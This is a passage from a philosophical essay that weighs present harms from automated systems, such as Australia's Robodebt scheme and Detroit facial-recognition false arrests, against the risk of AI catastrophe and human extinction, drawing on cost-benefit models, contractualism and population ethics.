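The average unlawful debt was about A$4,100, or US$3,000 at the exchange rates of the time. Even on the lower estimate, a recipient's yearly chance of getting one was about 20,000 times a Detroiter's chance of a false arrest. The recipient's expected loss was US$56 a year, compared with 14 cents for the Detroiter, even if we assume that every false arrest leads to six months in jail and value that at one-eightieth of a life. Someone already in jail has a much stronger claim than someone who already has a false debt, but among people who are only at risk, the benefit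 recipients have the stronger claim.

### The whole risk and the part a measure removes

If AI has a 10 percent chance of killing someone, nobody can offer to remove that whole risk, and a research grant will usually remove much less of it than a law or an international treaty. She may think the full 10 percent far outweighs any false debt, but the relevant comparison is between the debt and the reduction in her risk.

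The table shows what three measures would be worth to one person, with a statistical life valued at $12 million. The grant removes a hundred-thousandth of the risk of catastrophe, the law a hundredth, and the treaty half. These shares are invented for illustration. Each row uses a different probability of catastrophe, so readers can use the one they believe.

| Chance of dying in an AI catastrophe | Grant | Law | Treaty |
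|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | $0.0001 | $0.12 | $6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $0.01 | $12 | $600 |
| 1 percent | $1.20 | $1,200 | $60,000 |
| 10 percent | $12 | $12,000 | $600,000 |

In every row, the woman with the $3,000 debt has a stronger claim than anyone the grant protects. People protected by the law have a stronger claim than hers only if the risk of catastrophe is above 2.5 percent, and people protected by the treaty do if it is above one in 2,000. A person facing six months in jail, whose claim breaks even at one in 80, has a stronger claim than everyone except people whom the treaty would protect from a risk above 2.5 percent. Ruth, who will certainly die without help, has the strongest claim in every case.

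The law compares better if the present harm is also still only a risk. Suppose we could have stopped Robodebt before it began. On the wider count, each recipient had about a one-in-12 chance of a $3,000 debt over the life of the scheme, so her claim is worth about $245 and the break-even reduction is one in 49,000. If the risk of catastrophe is 1 percent, the law is worth $1,200 to each person. That is less than the claim of a woman who has already received her bill, but more than the claim of someone who might receive one later.

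Measures against present harms also remove only part of a risk. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026), the city's police now run 91 percent fewer face searches than in 2023. If false arrests fell in proportion, the change is worth about 13 cents a year to each Detroiter. The law in the table is worth almost the same if the chance of catastrophe is one in a million.

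Two people can therefore both accept the ex ante view and still disagree about AI policy, because one is thinking of a grant and the other of a treaty. Curran is describing something like the first column when she argues that we could reduce even a large risk by only a tiny amount.

### What people would pay for safety

The largest figures in the table are too high to take literally, since few people could pay $600,000. The value of a statistical life is based on what people will pay for small cuts in risk, and their willingness to pay for more safety falls once they have already spent a lot on it. The economist Charles Jones (2025) allows for this decline in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*

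In his model, one person stands for the whole population. She can spend part of her income on safety for ten years, after which the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. Jones assumes that the remaining risk is

δ₀(1 − φ) + δ₀φe^(−αx)

where δ₀ is the risk if she spends nothing, φ is the share of it that money can remove, x is the share of GDP she spends each year, and α measures how well the money works. His baseline is a 1 percent risk, of which spending can remove at most half. He sets α so that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that half. He values a life at $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption.

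A person who is 40 today will have fewer years left to lose ten years from now. After discounting, Jones values those remaining years at about 120 years of consumption, so removing half of a 1 percent risk is worth 60 percent of a year's income to her. She should spend on safety until another dollar spent on it is worth less to her than a dollar of consumption. On these assumptions, that means spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year, or almost 1.6 years' GDP over ten years. This removes two-thirds of the risk that spending can remove, lowering the total risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

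Because his inputs are uncertain, Jones also ran the model ten million times with different values. He varied the risk from zero to 2 percent, the share of that risk that spending could remove from none to all, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. On average, the best level of spending was 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33.1 percent, mostly when the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. When he let the risk go as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent. He gives no weight to future generations in any of these figures.

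The result depends on the starting probability and just as much on how well the money works. Solving Jones's baseline equation for other risks gives optimal spending of zero when the risk is below about 0.25 percent, and roughly 40 percent of GDP when it is 10 percent. Nobody has evidence about what spending a year's GDP on AI safety would achieve. The model also uses the same curve for all spending, so we can't use it to judge whether a cheap and unusually good project is worth funding when the risk is low. Jones compares his figures with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, though he admits there is little sense that this was the right amount.

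In Jones's model, one person gives up some of her own consumption to lower her own risk, and nobody is in Ruth's position. His result therefore supports a tax that everybody pays for everybody's safety, but it gives a government no reason to take the money from Ruth's treatment. Shulman and Thornley also argue, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending to prevent catastrophes. They think democratic governments can't use the longtermist argument for this spending, because that argument would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now.

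### Counting expected deaths instead

Someone who adds up benefits across people without limit also considers how many people each measure protects. In a country of 340 million facing a 1 percent risk, the grant prevents 34 expected deaths, although it is worth only $1.20 to each person. The law prevents 34,000 and the treaty 1.7 million, so on this view the woman's debt matters very little compared with any of the three.

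Even if the chance of catastrophe is one in a million, the law prevents 3.4 expected deaths. The 14 false arrests on the ACLU's list, counted as six months of life each, add up to less than a fifth of one death, so the law takes priority. At that chance, however, the grant would prevent only 0.0034 expected deaths, and even someone who aggregates without limit should prefer to spare the 14 people from false arrest.

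Comparing totals also changes the break-even for Robodebt. About 433,000 debts of $3,000 come to $1.3 billion, the value of 108 statistical lives. In a population of about 25 million, a measure would be worth as much if it cut each person's risk of death by one in 230,000. When we compared one debtor with one citizen, the cut had to be one in 4,000. Curran would not let the totals decide the matter, because the risk of extinction is correlated across people.

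### Do the two causes compete?

These comparisons all assume that helping one side takes something away from the other. Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, two AI researchers, argued in *Time* in 2023 that society can deal with present harms and the risk of extinction together, and that some of the same rules would help with both. Outside audits are a plausible example, because an auditor who tests whether a system discriminates can also test whether it behaves dangerously.

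*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs the opposite argument, that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, and questions each step. One step is that such talk increases hype and investment in AI. The paper offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT's success drew the investment, which then made people worry about extinction. Even if the talk had caused the hype, people wouldn't necessarily have neglected present harms as a result. Companies have their own reason to address those harms, which damage their brands.

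*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments, with 10,800 people in the US and the UK, that tested whether such narratives distract people. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in one newspaper's style so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely and how serious these were.

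The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the first and third experiments. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people thought more likely than extinction whatever they had read. The exception was the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple hypothesis tests, and it did not appear in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants.

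This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about biased software. It is weaker evidence about competition for resources, because participants rated each danger separately instead of dividing a budget, so they could be very worried about all of them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the result as evidence about individuals and leaves open whether talk of extinction affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

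Money for redress need not come from an AI safety budget. Detroit paid Robert Williams, and in June 2026 the Federal Court approved the Australian government's second round of compensation for Robodebt's victims, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Governments owe this money because they wronged people, regardless of any concern about extinction. The spending Jones recommends would come from everyone's consumption.

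Skilled people are harder to share. A regulator may have only a few engineers who can examine a complex system. While they check a benefits agency's classifier to find the 400 honest people it is about to cut off, they can't test a new AI model for dangerous abilities, and hiring more engineers takes years. Richards and colleagues point out that legislators have a similar problem with their time. How much the two causes compete therefore depends more on how many qualified people a government employs than on what the public worries about.

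## Victims who have not been born

The sums so far leave out people who don't yet exist. Arthur's 100 million citizens were all alive, and Jones gave no weight to future generations. Suppose that in 2045 an AI system kills everybody. Most of the dead would be people who are alive today. There are about eight billion of them, and governments and hospitals already have most of their names on file. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58, writes of his own prospects of reaching 65 "rather than being killed before then in an AI apocalypse". We can identify him as easily as Robert Williams, and the danger he has in mind is at most seven years away. He is in Ruth's position in every respect that bears on being identified, except that she will certainly die without help and he only may die.

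The catastrophe would also kill people born between now and 2045. At the present rate of some 130 million births a year, that is about two and a half billion people. Nobody could list them today, but each would have a name and a life by the time the system killed them.

Finally, the catastrophe would prevent the people who would have lived after 2045 from being born, rather than shortening their lives. They include almost all of the 100 trillion future people in Greaves and MacAskill's estimate.

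### Parfit's buried waste

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a community choosing between two energy policies. It chooses the cheaper one, which involves burying nuclear waste in a place that will be free of earthquakes for several centuries, and lives a little better as a result. Many centuries later, an earthquake releases radiation that kills thousands of people.

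Choosing the cheaper but riskier energy policy seems plainly wrong, but it is hard to say whom it wronged. Cheaper energy changed where people worked, whom they met and when they had children. A child conceived a month later comes from a different egg and sperm, and is a different child. After a few centuries, nobody alive would have existed under the safer policy. If the people killed by the radiation had lives worth living until then, the policy didn't make any of them worse off. This is the non-identity problem, which Curran sets aside. Parfit held that the policy is as bad as it would be if the same people had existed either way.

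AI policy raises the problem whenever its effects last for generations. If lax rules now lead to a world of constant, error-prone surveillance in 2200, the people living under it will owe their existence partly to those rules. The problem causes less trouble in the case of a girl born in 2033. She may owe her existence to an AI law we pass today, and so may have no complaint about that law. But if a company decides in 2045, when she is about twelve, to switch on a dangerous system that kills her, her claim against the company is as good as anybody's.

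The never-born are a harder case than statistical victims. The fifty unknown patients whom the faulty medical device will kill exist, but if humanity dies out, nobody will have missed being born. If it survives, the people of 2100 will have been born and will have lost nothing. Someone could therefore have a claim to be born only if we satisfied it. Zameska worried about standpoints that perhaps nobody occupies, but nobody could ever occupy the standpoint of a person whom extinction had prevented from existing.

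### No claim to be born

People who hold *person-affecting views* think that one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for someone. Most of them conclude that the never-born have no claims. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion from contractualism. She considers four reasons extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of births, end civilisation and rational life, bring pain or death to living people, and cause them psychological trauma. Contractualists accept only objections that people can make on their own behalf, so she rules out the first two.

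On this view, building an AI that killed everybody would be an enormous wrong, but only to the people it killed or terrified. If everyone instead freely chose to have no children, and nobody minded, humanity would die out and no one would have a complaint.

Parfit compared a war that kills 99 percent of humanity with one that kills everyone. If only the living count, the second war is worse by about 80 million deaths, on top of nearly eight billion. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between the first war and peace, because the survivors of the first could rebuild. On the person-affecting view, a shelter that kept a few thousand people alive through an AI catastrophe would save only those lives, while on Parfit's view it might save the whole human future. The disagreement matters less for measures that make the catastrophe less likely, since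 these protect the living too.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, object that Finneron-Burns and Frick both assume possible people can't be harmed by never existing, and so have no claim to be brought into existence. They find nothing in either philosopher's moral theory that requires this assumption. But if possible people do have such claims, contractualists must explain why a couple who decide against a third child don't wrong that possible child, who had much more at stake than they did.

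Denying these claims is also awkward, because even if a happy child has no claim to be born, a child who would live in agony surely has a claim not to be. Gustafsson and Kosonen note in *Prudential Longtermism* that people who accept this asymmetry may still have to give the far future great weight. For people who accept the asymmetry, an AI catastrophe that left vast numbers of people in misery would matter enormously, even if one that caused human extinction mattered only because of the people it killed.

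### Reasons that are nobody's claim

Frick thinks we have strong reasons to prevent extinction even though the never-born have no claim to exist. In his view, humanity is valuable in itself, and the right response to something valuable is to sustain it. We might similarly want to save a language with few speakers left, without thinking that we owe its survival to people who would have spoken it. This reason doesn't get stronger with each extra trillion people who could exist, and it doesn't require anyone to have as many children as possible.

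The philosopher Samuel Scheffler looks instead at what the living would lose. He argues that much of what people do has value for them partly because others will carry it on. A researcher working on a cure that may take eighty years would have little reason to continue if nobody would be alive to use it. According to Gustafsson and Kosonen, Scheffler denies that this gives her a selfish interest in humanity's survival.

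Neither account gives a way to weigh the survival of humanity against Ruth's claim to be saved. Frick had the same difficulty explaining how reasons of wellbeing could outweigh a trapped miner's claim. Comparing losses one person at a time can't settle how many patients a government may leave to die to reduce the chance of extinction by one in a million, since nobody suffers the loss of humanity in addition to their own loss.

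### Counting every future life

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) count future lives in full. The simplest way to do this is to compare whole futures, as total utilitarians do, without asking whether any particular person would be better off. A future full of good lives is then better than an empty one, whoever would have lived them. This also removes the non-identity problem, because the choice made by Parfit's community is worse if it replaces people who would have lived out their lives with others who die of radiation.

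Suppose Arthur's gift cuts the risk of an AI ending the human race by the same five in ten million. It then prevents 4,000 expected deaths among the eight billion people alive and preserves 50 million expected lives among the 100 trillion still to come. The ten patients and the 4,000 hardly matter in this calculation. Even a cut of one in a trillion would preserve 100 expected lives and so outweigh the patients. Shulman and Thornley reject the argument as a basis for government policy because of results like this.

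### Future people one at a time

In her chapter on future people's complaints, Curran finds most of them weak for the reasons that led her to favour the ten patients. She adds that projects meant to help the far future tend to offer each person either a tiny chance of a large benefit or a likely but small one. For example, funding research or public health might bring human progress forward by five years. We could be fairly confident that this would make later generations better off, and the total gain might be huge, but each person would gain only a little. On the ex post view, she sees this strictness as an advantage because it protects us from anyone who demands money to prevent a disaster that is almost certainly imaginary, however many victims he says it would have.

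Curran assumes that the number of future people stays the same whatever we do, to avoid having to decide what it is worth to bring someone into existence. Her argument therefore covers people whose lives we could make better or worse, but not people who are never born, who are the main reason longtermists care about extinction. It also doesn't show that a girl born in 2033 has a weaker claim than her parents, because a law that makes a catastrophe in 2045 less likely lowers the risk equally for all three.

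In *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Bob Fischer and an anonymous collaborator ask whether a contractualist donor should fund bednets through the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) or try to prevent extinction. They include the never-born in this comparison. Like Frick, they judge each person's claim by her prospects. They think a child who needs a net has a far stronger claim than anyone whom an extinction-prevention project might protect, because such a project lowers each person's risk so little.

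Fischer and his collaborator apply a second discount to the claims of people who don't exist yet, because any particular person is so unlikely to be born. A man produces about two trillion sperm in his lifetime and a woman has some 350,000 eggs, so one couple could have any of 700 quadrillion different children. Suppose a treaty cuts the risk of extinction from 10 to 5 percent. The treaty is worth less than a billionth of a second of life to each of those possible children, even if she would live for eighty years. Fischer and his collaborator think this is generous, since many philosophers deny that such people have any claims.

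This second discount goes too far. In the earlier example, a man buries poison where a family will dig a well in two hundred years. Every possible member of that family has about the same negligible chance of ever existing, so on this reasoning none of them has a claim worth mentioning against him. Yet he has made it nearly certain that a family will die. To condemn him, we have to think about whoever will drink the water, however unlikely it was that those particular people would be born. We can think the same way about people born before an AI catastrophe, but not about the never-born, because nobody will exist after extinction.

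Fischer concedes that, counting only people alive now, work against extinction could win even on contractualist terms if the risk from AI were high enough and the donor could reduce it enough. He says people commonly assume that such work might lower the risk by one in 10,000. One reader of the post supposed that a net might cut the most vulnerable children's risk of death by 0.3 percentage points. If both figures are right, the net reduces the child's risk by thirty times as much as the extinction work reduces anyone's. A project that cut the extinction risk by half a percentage point would beat the net, but Fischer doubts that most people's estimates of the risk, and of what a donor can do about it, are high enough for extinction work to win.

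Fischer also concedes that halving a 0.02 percent chance of being tortured for fifty years and then killed may matter more to a person than halving a 20 percent chance of dying now. So a small chance that AI will make people suffer horribly might create strong claims. But he thinks the chance is probably too low to count, and that citing it would be a strained excuse to a child who caught malaria because the money went elsewhere.

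### Mary's three dollars

Some of the post's readers attacked contractualism itself. One imagined Mary, who will die of a rare disease unless somebody spends a billion dollars on her cure. If 330 million Americans each paid $3, they could save her, and nobody's $3 matters nearly as much as her life, so contractualism seems to require collecting the money. The reader thought contractualists had turned the identifiable victim effect into a moral principle. The same reasoning also favors Mary over the nets, which cost about $3 each, because a child with a 0.3 percent chance of dying has a much weaker claim than she does.

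Another reader raised Francis's objection that the ex ante view saves one known person instead of a great many unknown ones. A third pointed out that Scanlon meant his theory to cover only what we owe to each other, which may be a small part of what matters.

Fischer replies to this last point that what we owe to each other may take priority over the rest of morality. He calls the problem of unknown victims "bad but not a dealbreaker". He would rather consult several imperfect theories and look for actions that most of them support, because in his experience people who insist on a perfectly consistent theory end up accepting conclusions that ought to horrify them. This is a reasonable way to use contractualism, but it makes his argument against work on extinction only one consideration among several.

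Fischer's answer about Mary causes more trouble. He welcomes another reader's suggestion that even a small chance of death could be relevant to a certain death, while the pleasure of an ice cream could not. This would justify the nets, because enough small chances of dying from malaria can then outweigh Mary's claim. But if those chances count, it is hard to see why a small chance of dying in an AI catastrophe shouldn't. A project that cut everyone's risk by one in 10,000 would prevent 800,000 expected deaths among the living. Fischer would then hold something close to Francis's theory, and his argument would work only against the claims of people not yet born.

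### Living people with very long futures

Gustafsson and Kosonen argue for longtermism without counting people who have not been born. Even if only people alive now matter, the far future could matter because some of them may live to see it. If medicine stopped ageing and everyone kept the yearly risk of death of a thirty-year-old American, about 0.13 percent, people would live for 770 years on average, and 27 percent would reach a thousand. Anyone with more than an 8 percent chance of receiving such a treatment has more expected years of life after the next century than during it.

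The stronger version of Gustafsson and Kosonen's argument depends on *uploading*, which means scanning a person's brain and running a simulation of it on a computer. If the simulation is conscious, and if what matters in survival is the continuity of a person's mental life, she could live on for a very long time and in many copies. They argue that each additional copy makes her future more valuable to her, so even a small chance of uploading could make her interests lie overwhelmingly in the far future. All these assumptions are open to dispute, and Gustafsson and Kosonen don't claim that the technology is likely to work.

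Their argument strengthens living people's claims to be protected from extinction, but it also strengthens Ruth's claim to be saved. With an 8 percent chance of the anti-ageing treatment, a thirty-year-old's expected remaining life rises from 50 years to about 107, so her claim to be spared a catastrophe roughly doubles. If Ruth is thirty, her claim to be saved roughly doubles too, since she may also live for centuries. The comparison with lesser harms does change. Someone with 50 years left might accept up to a one-in-100 risk of death to avoid six months in jail, but with 107 years left she would accept only about one in 215.

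Longer lives are also a reason to hurry. Gustafsson and Kosonen say that people who hope to benefit from these treatments should be willing to take greater existential risks with AI, because faster progress makes it likelier that the treatments will come in time. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts numbers on this. He assumes that people alive now have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if a superintelligent AI worked safely and ended ageing. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, the launch raises their life expectancy as long as

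(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97 percent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be one in three.

Bostrom doesn't recommend a 97 percent risk. When waiting would make the launch safer, a delay is often better in his model, usually of a few years. Life expectancy is also a poor guide for someone who would rather have her 40 years than a one in 35 chance of 1,400. Bostrom considers only people who already exist and leaves the interests of future generations for later work. At a risk of 50 percent, the launch raises the average remaining life of the living from 40 years to 700, but it also gives humanity an even chance of having no descendants. Anyone who gives weight to the people who would then never be born, or who agrees with Frick that humanity is worth sustaining, has a strong reason to refuse that gamble. Häggström calls the case for pressing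 ahead "abhorrent".

### The falsely accused of 2055

The kinds of harm AI already causes will also have victims who are not yet born. In 2036 the police will probably match an innocent person to a photograph of someone else, and an agency will stop an honest claimant's benefits. Nobody can name these people today, just as nobody can name the people a catastrophe might kill. Most of them are alive now, but by 2055 some of the people wrongly arrested will have been born in the 2030s. Anyone who dismisses the claims of a girl born in 2033 because she does not exist yet must do so whether an AI might kill her at twelve or a false match might put her in jail at 22.

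If we count a future person's claims in both cases, we can compare them as we would a living person's. At the known American rate, her chance of a false arrest over fifty adult years is about one in 3.4 million. Even if the true rate were a hundred times higher and every arrest led to six months in jail, a law that removed the whole danger would be worth less to her than one that cut her risk of dying in a catastrophe by one in a million. The result is different if she will one day depend on benefits. Avoiding something like Robodebt would have been worth as much to each Australian recipient as a one-in-49,000 cut in the risk of death, about twenty times what she would gain from the law against catastrophe.
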